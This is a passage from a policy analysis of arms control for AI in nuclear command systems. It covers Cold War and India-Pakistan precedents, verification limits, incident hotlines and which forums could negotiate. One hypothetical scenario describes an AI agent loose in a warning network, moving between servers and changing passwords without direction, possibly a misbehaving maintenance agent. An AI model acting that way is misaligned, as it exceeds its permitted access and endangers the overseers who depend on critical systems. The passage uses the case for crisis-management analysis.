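Nuclear-armed rivals have accepted similar limits before. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles, both signed in May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means of verification. The promise covered only equipment used to check compliance, mainly photographic satellites, which Washington did not officially acknowledge until 1978. It did not protect ordinary communications satellites.

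The promise seems to have held. In 1975 bright infrared light from the western Soviet Union dazzled American warning satellites, and press reports blamed a Soviet laser. The US government investigated and found that the light came from burning gas pipelines. The two countries repeated the promise in later treaties, and it lapsed when the last of these, New START, expired in February 2026. They never fought each other directly while the promise was in force, and each had a strong interest in the other's satellites working, because the treaties depended on them. Neither condition would hold for a ban on attacking NC3 during a war.

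The 1989 US-Soviet Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities comes closest to this subject. It required each side to prevent its forces from interfering with the other's command and control networks in a way that could injure personnel or damage equipment. It defined interference as actions that "hamper, interrupt or limit" the systems used to control forces. Personnel who noticed interference could inform the other side, which had to stop it if its own activities were the cause. The agreement would have covered harmful jamming, whatever its purpose, but not an intruder who silently copied data.

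The clause also applied only in peacetime and only when the two countries' forces were operating near each other. There is little public evidence about how often either side used it. An older agreement from 1971 has no such limits on distance. It requires each government to notify the other immediately of signs of interference with its missile-warning systems or related communications if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war, but it doesn't forbid the interference itself.

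In December 1988, India and Pakistan agreed to a ban that applies in wartime. Each promised not to take, encourage or take part in any action "aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" the other's nuclear installations, which include reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores of radioactive material. Every 1 January since 1992, the two governments have exchanged lists of their sites' latitudes and longitudes. Each reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list.

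India and Pakistan kept exchanging lists through the Kargil war of 1999, several later crises and the fighting of May 2025, and neither is known to have attacked a listed site. This is the best evidence that such a promise can survive a war. But attacking a reactor would have done little to help either side win, and could have spread radioactive material across the region. A command centre is a far more useful target. The agreement doesn't cover command centres, so India could have hit the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons without breaking it.

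The relevant promise in each of these agreements applies whatever weapon the attacker uses. The ban that is on the dialogue's agenda would be unusual because it would cover only attacks by AI or uncrewed systems.

### One clause, four cases

Suppose several states agree to this sentence: "No party shall use AI or an uncrewed system to damage, disable or interfere with another party's NC3, in peace or in war." Their definition of NC3 includes early warning and shared systems, and their definition of uncrewed systems excludes missiles and bombs.

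If a remotely piloted drone hit a warning radar, that would be a breach even if the drone had no AI and the attacker only wanted to protect its conventional missiles, because the clause applies regardless of intent. If the clause used the words "aimed at" from the India-Pakistan agreement, the attacker could argue that it had aimed at the radar's conventional role. Doing the same damage with a cruise missile would not be a breach.

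Suppose engineers find an implant in a command network that has so far only copied messages. The clause doesn't forbid this, whether people or an AI agent planted the implant, because nothing has been damaged, disabled or interfered with. But the victim can't be sure that the implant would never do more. To ban such implants, the drafters would have to add the word "enter" and accept losing the intelligence that this kind of access provides.

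In the next case, a ground station jams a satellite that carries both nuclear orders and ordinary military traffic. The clause allows this if technicians operate the jammer by hand, but may forbid it if software chooses the frequencies as the satellite tries to escape the jamming. The victim receives the same interference either way. Jiang considers jamming and other attacks that leave no wreckage especially dangerous because they are reversible and hard to trace, which may tempt a state to use them to probe a rival during a crisis.

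Finally, a crewed aircraft bombs a command bunker. The clause permits this attack, though it could be the most dangerous of the four, because it may kill the people who control the nuclear forces and could easily look like the start of a nuclear strike. The attacker could even cite the clause as evidence that the parties had discussed such attacks and chosen to forbid only some of them.

| Case | Clause as written | With "by any means" in place of AI and uncrewed systems |
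|---|---|---|
| Drone hits a warning radar | Breach | Breach |
| Implant copies messages | No breach | No breach unless the text forbids entry |
| Jamming of a shared satellite | Depends on the software | Breach |
| Crewed aircraft bombs a bunker | No breach | Breach |

A ban on attacking NC3 with drones or AI would have some value even if bombers and missiles remained. Drones and AI make attacks cheaper and possible for more states, and an autonomous system might attack a nuclear site by mistake. The benefit would be small, though, if armed forces switched to other weapons, and the states most able to attack NC3 have plenty of those.

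Negotiators could combine the two approaches. They could forbid attacks by any means on a short list of systems that matter most to nuclear command, such as the main warning radars and command posts. For the much larger group of shared systems, they could forbid only attacks in which software selects the target without a person's approval. This would preserve most of states' conventional options and protect the bunker in the last case.

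### Would armed forces give up these attacks?

Some countries' plans for fighting a nuclear war rely on attacking command systems. Acton notes that the United States openly says it would try to limit the damage it suffered in such a war, that Russia is believed to have a similar doctrine, and that India may be moving towards one. Disrupting an enemy's command would give the attacker more time to destroy missiles on the ground and make the enemy's retaliation less coordinated, so the attacker's missile defences would have fewer warheads to stop at once. If a government gave up this option, millions more of its own people might die in a nuclear war.

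The option of attacking NC3 also features in missile defence. Jiang describes an American strategy called "left of launch", which means disabling missiles before they are fired, for instance by hacking their control systems. The 2025 order that began the Golden Dome missile defence programme called for ways to defeat missiles before launch. Such methods look most promising against a small arsenal like North Korea's, and an American president is unlikely to give them up in that case.

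These attacks may achieve less than their supporters hope. Acton thinks a cyberattack could at best act as a "pause button", because nuclear-armed states probably have several command systems and, given time, could find ways to launch without electronics. Attackers would also struggle to test a cyber weapon against a network they have never fully seen. A state that fears such an attack might let more officers launch without orders from the top, or remove the electronic locks on its weapons in case hackers used them to block a launch. Both steps would make an unauthorised launch more likely, possibly against the attacker's own cities.

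A simple calculation shows when attacking command systems would make sense. Let p be the chance of nuclear war if the attacker leaves NC3 alone, and q the chance if it attacks. Let f be the share of the damage that the attack would prevent if nuclear war came. The attack reduces the damage the attacker can expect only if:

q × (1 − f) < p

Suppose the attack would prevent 20 per cent of the damage from a nuclear war. If the chance of war is 10 per cent, the attack makes sense only if it keeps that chance below 12.5 per cent, because 12.5 × 0.8 is 10. If the chance of war is already 90 per cent, the attack makes sense even if it makes war certain, because 100 × 0.8 is less than 90.

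| Chance of nuclear war without the attack | Highest chance at which an attack that prevents 20% of the damage breaks even | The same, if it prevents 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.25% | 10% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 20% |
| 40% | 50% | 80% |
| 90% | Worthwhile even if war becomes certain | Worthwhile even if war becomes certain |

The numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores any advantage the attack might bring in a conventional war. It suggests that armed forces would lose least from a ban in peacetime and early in a conventional war, when an attack on NC3 is most likely to do more harm than good. A ban that lapsed once someone had used a nuclear weapon would keep much of the benefit and leave damage limitation open as a last resort. But a state planning to use cyberattacks at that point would want to plant its malware beforehand, so the ban would have to forbid intrusion from the start,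 which would remove part of that last resort. A leader might also wrongly conclude that nuclear war was almost certain and break the ban when it mattered most.

The North Korean problem is easier to solve, because states could make the promise only to each other. The United States could then accept limits towards China and Russia, which it has little chance of disarming, without accepting them towards North Korea. China might still object that methods developed against North Korea would also work against China. Jiang says that Chinese strategists already worry about American cyber operations for this reason.

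American critics have a different complaint about fairness, that any agreement would restrict the United States more than China. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) anticipates this objection and concedes that Beijing has a poor record of keeping promises, such as the 2015 cybersecurity deal. CNAS replies that established American policy on military AI would let diplomats promote responsible behaviour without limiting American capabilities. That answer works better for general principles than for a ban, which would limit capabilities by design. A stronger reply is that the United States also has a lot to lose from attacks on NC3, because its forces depend heavily on satellites. Acton describes Chinese and Russian anti-satellite weapons as a major worry for American nuclear command.

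Armed forces may also want to avoid limits on how they use the technology while it is new. Perry World House considers this obstacle real but often overstated, because armed forces absorb new technology slowly and an agreement now would govern capabilities that will keep changing for years. This argument is more convincing for drones, which need crews, bases and doctrine, than for malware, which a small team can change in days.

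### Would shared systems become a shelter?

If a ban protected shared systems, a state could use them to fight a conventional war and expect its enemy not to attack them. It could even add a minor nuclear task to an ordinary satellite to protect it. An enemy that obeyed the ban could suffer serious losses. Acton (2018) notes that Russia's early-warning radars also track objects in space and could help Russia attack satellites. In a conventional war, the United States might therefore want to destroy those radars to protect its own satellites. Under a full ban, it would have to leave them working and accept the losses.

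Crawford proposes separating nuclear and conventional roles. The draft code recommends dedicated NC3 communications that conventional forces don't share, and advises states not to place nuclear weapons next to their high command or warning sites. An enemy could then attack conventional systems without hitting nuclear ones. Separation would take years and cost a lot, particularly for the United States, which has moved towards shared equipment. It would also make nuclear systems easier to identify if an enemy broke its promise not to attack them.

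States could model a ban on attacking NC3 on the law of armed conflict. The 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions restricts attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even when they are military targets, if an attack could release forces that would kill many civilians. A nuclear power station loses this protection if it supplies electricity in "regular, significant and direct support" of military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. A ban on attacking NC3 could include a similar exception and require the attacker to warn the other side first. A radar that guided attacks on satellites could lose its protection, while one that only occasionally helped conventional forces would keep it.

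The two sides would argue about what counted as significant support. A warning would also give the defender time to prepare, but it would tell the defender that the coming attack was conventional, which it would not otherwise know. The United States has not ratified the protocol, so it might accept the idea more readily in a new text that did not refer to the protocol.

### Would lists reveal targets?

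An attacker can't avoid a site it doesn't know about, but a state that lists its command posts gives its enemy a list of targets. The danger is greater for NC3 than for the reactors on the India-Pakistan lists, because reactors are hard to hide and some command posts survive only by staying hidden. A list of computer networks would be even more dangerous because it would show hackers where to start.

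States could limit the list to large warning radars and the main command posts, which are already well known, so listing them would reveal little. A general promise not to knowingly attack command systems could cover mobile and secret posts. For networks, the text could name functions, such as sending launch orders, without naming equipment. The 1972 agreements took this approach, protecting satellites that one side did not yet officially admit to having.

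An attacker might treat anything missing from a partial list as a permitted target, so the text should say that the list only gives examples. That wording couldn't protect a secret bunker that an attacker mistook for an ordinary one, but a state that keeps a bunker secret has already chosen to rely on concealment.

### What about outsiders, and what about war?

A ban binds only the states that join it. An agreement between Russia and the United States would not have prohibited Ukraine from attacking Russia's warning radars, as it did in 2024. An agreement among a few nuclear-armed states also could not stop a third party from carrying out a cyberattack, which Acton warns a country could blame on its main rival.

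A ban could still change how the victim reacted. The India-Pakistan agreement forbids each government to encourage or take part in an attack, "directly or indirectly". A similar clause would have required the United States to refuse Ukraine intelligence or weapons for use against the radars, and would have given Russia grounds to demand an explanation before assuming that Washington was behind the attack. Russia would also have needed a way to check the answer. Allies would dislike the clause, because it would limit the help they could expect when fighting a nuclear-armed enemy.

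The most basic doubt is whether any state would keep the promise in a major war. A government that believed it was losing might attack whatever would help it most, and no court could stop it. Crawford does not expect states to negotiate a treaty on NC3, and proposes a voluntary code modelled on the Hague Code of Conduct, a 2002 agreement on ballistic missiles. The Hague Code has 144 subscribing states, including five with nuclear weapons but not China. These states mainly commit to giving launch notifications and making yearly declarations, which is a much smaller sacrifice than leaving an enemy's command system alone.

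Even so, each side would have reasons to keep the promise that don't depend on law. Each could lose its own command system, and each is in danger if the other's leaders can no longer tell a false alarm from an attack. The promise could also shape how armed forces prepare before a war. If planners left warning radars off their target lists and trained officers to ask permission before striking a shared satellite, a commander who wanted to attack either would have to seek approval first. A determined government could override this modest safeguard in minutes. It would work best against attacks that senior leaders had not considered, such as a drone unit choosing a nearby radar because it was on the way to another target.

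## How could compliance be checked and incidents explained?

A state could break most of the promises discussed so far without any outsider noticing. Rivals can see physical damage and some deployments, but almost nothing of the software or how officers use it.

### What can a rival see?

Satellites can photograph a burnt radar, and coastal radars can track a drone that enters a forbidden zone. But a photograph doesn't show whether a person or a program chose the target, so states would find a ban on autonomous attacks harder to check than a ban on all drone attacks. An autonomous drone can look exactly like a remotely piloted one, and a software update can turn one into the other overnight. Anyone can read a published doctrine, but it contains what the government wants its rivals to believe.

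Rivals can't see which programs run in a command post, and they may never find a cyber implant that nobody has used. Finding out whether a person or the software really makes the decisions is harder still. A defector could describe the official procedure but couldn't say whether a frightened president would simply accept the software's recommendation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns that countries may have "no means of verification of human control" over nuclear weapons.

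Spies and hackers can fill some of these gaps. But a government that learns of a breach this way often can't say so without exposing its source. And if the agreement forbids entering nuclear networks, hacking one to check for compliance would itself be a breach.

### Why counting doesn't work for software

Missile treaties work because inspectors can count and measure missiles. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart with a neutron detector. Fujimoto and Benz use this case to show that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements, which trained experts can check independently. They know of no equivalent for AI. Researchers are learning to interpret neural networks, but their methods can't yet produce evidence that all experts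 would accept.

A missile also takes months to build and can be in only one place, whereas anyone can copy a program in seconds. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the fingerprints of the files in a command post. A match would show that those computers held the approved version that day. It wouldn't show that there were no other computers, that nobody changed the software after the inspectors left, or that officers still questioned its output.

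*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) makes a similar point about commercial data centres, where inspectors would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted computations from forbidden ones. It discusses building controls into AI chips, such as allowing them to run only with a valid licence. These controls might help to enforce limits on training very large models, which requires thousands of specialised chips. Most research on checking AI agreements, including *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), concerns development and use on that scale, but a program that filters radar tracks might need only one ordinary computer.

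Inspecting NC3 would also expose its weaknesses, revealing much more than counting warheads on a missile does. To confirm that a launch order needs a person's approval, inspectors would have to trace the order's path, and would learn which link an enemy could cut. To confirm that officers can check a model's warnings, inspectors would have to learn what data the model uses, which would help an enemy feed it false data.

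States have resisted less intrusive inspections than these. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control for years, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence instead, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The same paper notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against checks under the Biological Weapons Convention to protect their trade secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand "challenge inspections" of one another, but none has taken place, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes political will and privacy as likely to be large obstacles even to inspecting weapons factories, and governments would surely guard their nuclear command posts more closely.

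### Declarations, reports and reviews

For these reasons, it makes more sense to judge an agreement by what each side would learn from it than by whether it could detect every violation. Lonergan (2026) takes this approach to the talks between the United States and China on AI in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* Because the talks include no verification or enforcement, she treats them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and might prevent accidental escalation.

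The Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, drew up a list of such measures for the US State Department. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) sorts them into four groups: limits on the use of AI, safety standards, crisis communication, and education and cooperation. Within each group, the measures are ordered by the effort they require. Those for crisis communication range from an ambassador's WhatsApp message to a hotline connecting the American, Russian and Chinese presidents.

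The easiest measure is a national declaration, in which a government tells its rivals and the public what it won't let AI do. The European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* suggests a public pledge to keep AI-enabled systems out of NC3 unless they are "reliable, transparent, and trustworthy". Each government would judge for itself which systems met that standard, so it could evade the pledge without lying. A more specific declaration is harder to fake, especially in an open society. A secret automatic launch system in the United States would need contractors, crews and funding from Congress, and anyone involved might reveal it. Outsiders have fewer ways to catch the Chinese or Russian government in a lie, so declarations from those governments are weaker evidence.

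Governments would send each other regular reports, perhaps once a year, answering the same questions each time. The reports might list the NC3 functions that use machine learning, the steps that need a person's approval, and any changes since the last report. The European Leadership Network's framework could supply some of the questions, such as what would trigger an audit of an automated decision and which functions have backups. The obvious way to cheat is to leave something out, as India and Pakistan each reportedly did in their first lists of nuclear sites. Rivals could check each report against earlier ones, intelligence and public tenders. If a defence ministry asked industry for fully automated warning software and its next report didn't mention any, rivals could ask why.

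In a domestic audit or fail-safe review, experts report to a government on its own nuclear safeguards. Rivals learn that the review took place and perhaps how it worked, but not what it found. In 2022, Congress required the latest American review. It ended in 2024 with a briefing to Congress, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*. The paper also describes workshops on the method with experts and officials from China, France, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan.

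A government could announce a review and never hold it, or let the office that built a system approve it. The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes that US Strategic Command help assess AI in the systems it operates, which would involve the people who know those systems best but make the assessment less independent. The memo gives better advice on testing, which is to try the software with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, since a government that faked such a test would mostly mislead itself.

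### Test standards and exercises

Under shared test standards, experts from both sides would agree on how to test a system, and each state would then test its own. For example, they could agree on how to measure the share of false alarms that officers pass on to their leaders. To show with 95 per cent confidence that this share is below 1 per cent, a state would need about 300 trials without a mistake. A perfect record over 20 trials would show only that the share is below about 14 per cent.

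Participants in Wehsener and colleagues' workshops thought that states could agree on standards without revealing how their systems work. But they warned that a state which shared too much about its testing could help an adversary improve its own systems. A state could cheat by testing rested officers, training the software on the test cases, or reporting the score of a version it doesn't use. The United States and China already plan to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Those talks could familiarise each side with the other's methods before anyone raised nuclear systems.

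Exercise notifications are the easiest of these measures to check, because rivals can see whether an exercise matches its description. One military tells another the dates, area and forces taking part. In July 2026 the European Leadership Network proposed that notifications include exercises with autonomous systems, citing the Vienna Document, under which European states already announce large military activities. A state could still disguise preparations for an attack as an exercise, or omit what its software was doing.

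The United States and Russia have a good system for sending such notices. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes two offices set up under a 1987 agreement, one in the US State Department and the other in what is now Russia's defence ministry. Staff in the American centre work around the clock, translate messages immediately, and test the line every two hours. Negotiators agreed the message formats in advance, so nobody has to ask a minister before sending a notice. In 2022, the year Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the American centre sent 1,182 notices under the New START treaty and received 891.

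The centre recorded nearly 12,900 messages under New START from 2017 to 2022, but only 26 about cybersecurity, including those exchanged with other European states. This is partly because missile movements are routine, unlike cyber incidents. States also had less reason to hide missiles that inspectors could count. AI incidents are more like cyberattacks than missile movements, so a new channel might carry very few messages unless states also used it for routine ones.

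### The 1971 accidents agreement

The accidents agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in September 1971 requires each state to notify the other immediately of interference with missile-warning systems, of unidentified objects detected by those systems if they could create a risk of nuclear war, and of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. Each state must also keep improving its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The two states were to send urgent messages mainly over the hotline between Washington and Moscow.

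The interference clause fits AI well because a state can report interference before it knows whether a hacker, a faulty program or an AI agent caused it. The agreement has no expiry date, but it has never included China. It also doesn't specify what a notice should contain or set any deadline other than "immediately".

A more basic weakness of the clause is that the state that must send the notice is the one whose warning system has suffered interference, and it may not want to tell a rival that an attack has worked. The other side can't check compliance, since only the owner of a warning network can see most of the interference with it. There is little public evidence of how often either government has used the clause.

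The agreement also required each country to give advance notice of missile launches beyond its own territory in the other's direction. This and other early rules covered only some launches. A 1988 agreement, described in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*, filled the gaps by requiring at least 24 hours' notice of every long-range ballistic missile launch. Rules for reporting AI incidents could likewise begin with a general duty to notify and later specify exact formats.

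*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposes an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" between Washington and Beijing, modelled on the 1971 US-Soviet Accidents Measures Agreement. It also proposes that the two countries announce large AI training runs and the deployment of new military AI. A duty to report incidents seems easier to accept than a duty to announce new weapons, because announcing weapons would help the other side prepare against them.

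### Would anyone answer the hotline?

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Elmgren and Koh, 2026) describes how poorly existing links between Washington and Beijing have worked. Calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. A call on the defence ministries' telephone link requires 48 hours' notice, and China did not use the link during the dispute over its balloon in 2023.

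The reason may be slow decision-making as well as bad temper. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) quotes Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". A faster telephone link wouldn't shorten that delay, but prepared messages might, if the leadership approved them in advance and let a duty officer send them. Gottemoeller and Zhukov acknowledge that China's government isn't used to routine messages without supervision from above, but Russia and China already notify each other of missile launches.

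Elmgren and Koh propose that civilian agencies run an AI channel, because governments often cut military contacts to show displeasure. The agencies would use it regularly and discuss only technical facts, not blame. This design suits incidents such as a runaway commercial model or a theft by criminals. It suits NC3 less well, because Elmgren and Koh would handle clearly hostile acts by a state through other channels, and nobody knows at first whether a failure in a warning network is a hostile act.

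AsiaOne reports that Tianjiao Jiang, who proposed the ban on autonomous attacks described in the previous section, wants a separate military hotline for AI incidents. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren would instead adapt existing defence channels and add joint reviews after incidents. A military link with a civilian backup looks best for nuclear warning. When the United States raised its forces' alert level on 11 September 2001, the Pentagon's link to Moscow was down, so the State Department's centre told Russia that the move was "not directed at Russia".

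A message also has to reach the right people. In 1995 Norway told Russia's foreign ministry about a research rocket launch, but the notice never reached the officers who watched for missiles. They detected the rocket, and Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases used to order a nuclear strike. As of 17 November 2026, the American and Chinese governments had not said who would staff the incident channel they agreed on in September, or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

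### A warning network fails

Suppose two nuclear-armed states, A and B, are in a naval stand-off. The software that processes A's satellite warnings suddenly drops half its data. Engineers find a program moving between servers and changing passwords without anyone directing it, which suggests an AI agent. B's military may have sent it, or B may have sent it to spy and lost control of it. It could also belong to criminals or a third country, or be A's own maintenance agent misbehaving.

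A can't find out which in time. The cybersecurity company FireEye disclosed the SolarWinds hack, which reached several US government departments, in December 2020, but American officials didn't formally blame Russian intelligence until the following April. A missile from B could arrive in half an hour. A's leaders therefore need to know whether missiles are coming before they need to know who sent the agent. The times below are invented, but they fit the warning sequence described earlier.

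| Minutes after the failure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Disconnects the software and switches to backup sensors | Doesn't know about the failure |
| 3–5 | Reports signs of interference from an unknown source, and asks whether B has launched anything | A duty officer confirms receipt |
| 5–10 | Keeps its forces at their current readiness and says so | Says that it has launched no missiles, and orders its hackers to stop any activity in A's warning systems |
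| 10–15 | Checks with radar for missiles launched around minute 0 | Turns back aircraft near A, and says whether it has found an operation of its own |
| 15–30 | Leaders speak if doubts remain | Leaders speak if doubts remain |

A shouldn't identify the damaged sensors in its notice or reveal whether the backups work, because B could use this information in an attack. At this stage, A only has to prove that the message is genuine, not that there was interference. This is a reason to use authenticated text instead of a voice that AI could fake. The link must also be separate from the failed network.

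B's first reply is difficult because the duty officer must be able to find out within five minutes whether B has launched anything, and must have permission to answer. The officer may not know about B's secret cyber operations and so can't honestly deny them. A safe reply would cover only launches and promise a second message. AsiaOne suggests that the second message could say that the operation was accidental or unauthorised, or that B is still investigating.

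A denial by itself proves very little, because B would probably send one in any case. Suppose A thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that B is preparing to attack. B would deny it 95 per cent of the time if innocent and 90 per cent of the time if guilty. After the denial, the chance of an attack is:

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 9.5 per cent

Turning back aircraft is better evidence because it would weaken a real attack, and A can watch it happen on radar. If B would do this 80 per cent of the time when innocent but only 10 per cent when guilty, the chance that B is guilty falls from 9.5 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. Radar showing no incoming missiles would lower it further, at least for missiles launched at the start. B should therefore spend its first minutes on actions that A can see.

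If the agent does belong to B, stopping it at once would look like a confession, so B might leave it running to keep its denial believable. The agreement could reduce this temptation by stating that stopping an activity is not an admission of responsibility. The 1989 US-Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities is a useful precedent because it required a state to end harmful interference once the other side had reported it.

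A and B can wait until the crisis is over to establish who was to blame. A could then give B a sample of the agent's code, with anything about A's network removed. B could still deny responsibility, and A could have forged the sample. Wehsener and colleagues suggest an international centre to investigate cyberattacks on AI, but investigators would want A's full records, which A would be reluctant to release. They might find that the agent resembled known tools but be unable to prove who had ordered its use. That finding would still be useful if it helped both sides prevent a repeat.

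### Are promises worthless if nobody can check them?

The usual objection, that honest states would keep such promises while dishonest ones broke them in secret, is serious when a state gains by cheating and loses by being the only one to comply. But some restraints serve a state even if its rival cheats. A restraint is of this kind if a state whose rival is already cheating would do no better by cheating too.

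Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons usually passes this test. If B secretly let a machine launch its missiles, A would be in more danger, but copying B would only add the risk of an accidental launch by A. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* supports some nuclear uses of AI, but concludes that reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably harm stability more than help it. The main exception is a state that expects an enemy to kill its leaders and destroy its forces in a first strike. It might want an automatic response whatever its rivals did.

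Restraint in attacking NC3 gives mixed results:

| Agenda item | Does restraint pay if the rival cheats? | Could the rival see a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Common definitions | Yes, if they reveal no secrets | Mostly, from official statements |
| A person decides on nuclear use | Usually | No |
| Independent checks on AI warnings | Yes, while there is time for them | No |
| No physical attacks on warning systems | Often, early in a conventional war | Yes, though not always who attacked |
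| No disabling of warning systems by hacking | Often, early in a conventional war | Perhaps, but the cause may be unclear |
| No entry into nuclear networks | No | Sometimes |

If B has blinded some of A's warning radars, A may want to do the same to B. If it did, both would be more likely to mistake a false alarm for an attack, so A might be safer if B could still see that no missiles were coming. This reasoning fails if A's radars are helping B's enemies, or if A believes that nuclear war is almost certain and wants to limit the damage.

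If one state stopped entering its rival's nuclear networks while the rival kept spying, it would lose intelligence and get nothing in return. A ban on entry would therefore require much better detection than states have now. States could agree sooner not to disable each other's warning systems, because that restraint often makes sense anyway.

An agreement can be useful even when it commits states only to what already suits them, though the opposite objection is that they then don't need one. The Lima promise may be an example, if AI Frontiers is right that no leader would hand the decision to AI. A rival can't know what a leader intends, so a private policy doesn't reassure anyone. States also need to agree on what a message means and to have someone ready to answer it. A hotline, for example, works only if both sides agree to have one, even though neither can verify what the other says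 on it.

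## Who should take part, and is a limited dialogue worth holding?

Two governments are enough to set up a hotline, but a definition of human control becomes more useful as more nuclear-armed states accept it. Different agenda items therefore suit different groups of countries, and no existing forum suits every item.

### Two countries, five, nine or everyone

The United States and China lead the world in AI and have the most active channel. They could raise nuclear command through the dialogue and incident channel they agreed on in September 2026. But they have little experience of nuclear talks with each other, and their governments divide responsibility differently. In China, the foreign ministry's arms-control department handles AI as well as nuclear weapons and missiles, AsiaOne reports, while in Washington the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon share responsibility. Both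 delegations would also need military officers who know how the warning systems work. A bilateral agreement would leave out Russia, which has the largest arsenal of the three and a retaliatory system that may need only a few junior officers to launch.

Washington and Moscow have the opposite problem, because they have good procedures for communicating but poor relations. In October 2025 Mennesson and Harjani, writing for the Singapore think tank RSIS, put the American stockpile at about 3,700 warheads, Russia's at about 4,309 and China's at about 600. Since 1971 the United States and Russia have had a duty to report interference with warning systems, and they have permanently staffed centres that can carry the reports. They could agree, without a new treaty, that this duty covers interference by an AI agent, whoever sent it. But the war in Ukraine has badly damaged most contacts. In September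 2026 Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association wrote that the Trump administration had not engaged constructively with either Russia or China on nuclear weapons since New START expired.

The P5 process includes all three countries and has produced two glossaries. Britain, France and the United States already use the same sentence on human control, so only China and Russia would have to change their positions to agree on a joint text. The five leaders have agreed on a statement before, declaring in January 2022 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", but such statements may not change much. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later and went on to make nuclear threats. Still, Russia's own reasoning supports using the P5. It opposed the 2025 UN resolution on AI in nuclear command because it thought the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject first, according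 to Mennesson and Harjani.

The P5 leaves out India and Pakistan, which fought each other in 2025. They have agreements to build on, including one from 2007 that requires each to tell the other immediately about a nuclear-weapons accident that could cause fallout or war. They could extend it to cover accidents involving AI. They might find it harder to settle what a larger agreement should cover. Mennesson and Harjani report that Pakistan abstained on the UN resolution partly because the resolution ignored dangers outside NC3. Pakistan may have meant AI-assisted conventional strikes on its nuclear forces, which India would be reluctant to rule out. India also plans its forces with China in mind, and may not want limits that China doesn't share.

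No forum brings together all nine nuclear-armed states, and talks among them would have to cover 36 pairs of countries, compared with ten in the P5. Israel would have to admit that it has nuclear weapons, and other governments would worry that a seat for North Korea implied acceptance of its arsenal. The nine could probably agree only on a general promise, which they can make more easily through separate national declarations, as seven already have.

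UN forums include countries that have no nuclear weapons but would suffer in a nuclear war. Mennesson and Harjani value the 2025 resolution mainly because it keeps the subject under discussion. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, argues that the resolution is limited by rivalry and by the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. That divide is partly about whether military AI has benefits worth mentioning. Britain, France and the United States complained that the resolution neglected those benefits, but Mexico, which led the work on it, wanted governments to "avoid a narrative of the benefits of artificial intelligence for military purposes", as quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*.

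The UN's long-running talks on autonomous weapons are a discouraging precedent. In November 2026 states agreed only to hold more talks. American and Russian opposition weakened the text and left open whether any future rules would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The REAIM summits on military AI can produce more detailed texts because the governments that attend are mostly willing. Russia calls these summits "destructive" in its June 2026 paper and argues that a narrow circle is writing standards to impose on everyone else (Russian Federation). A REAIM text is therefore unlikely to become the common wording for a nuclear agreement.

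| Format | What it could settle | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| US-China | Incident messages, a fuller promise of human control, limits on attacking each other's NC3 | Russia, and a habit of nuclear talks |
| US-Russia | How the 1971 agreement applies to AI, questions about Perimeter and Poseidon | China, and working political relations |
| P5 | Definitions and a joint statement | India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea |
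| India-Pakistan | Notices of AI accidents, a wider ban on attacking nuclear sites | China |
| All nine | A general promise | A forum |
| UN | Public expectations and voluntary reports | Support from nuclear-armed states |
| REAIM | Detailed voluntary practices | Russia, and China's endorsement of the 2024 text |

Governments can use more than one format. Pairs of rivals could set up incident procedures, which depend on their forces and telephone links, while the P5 worked on definitions. India and Pakistan could adopt those definitions without joining the group.

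### What unofficial talks have contributed

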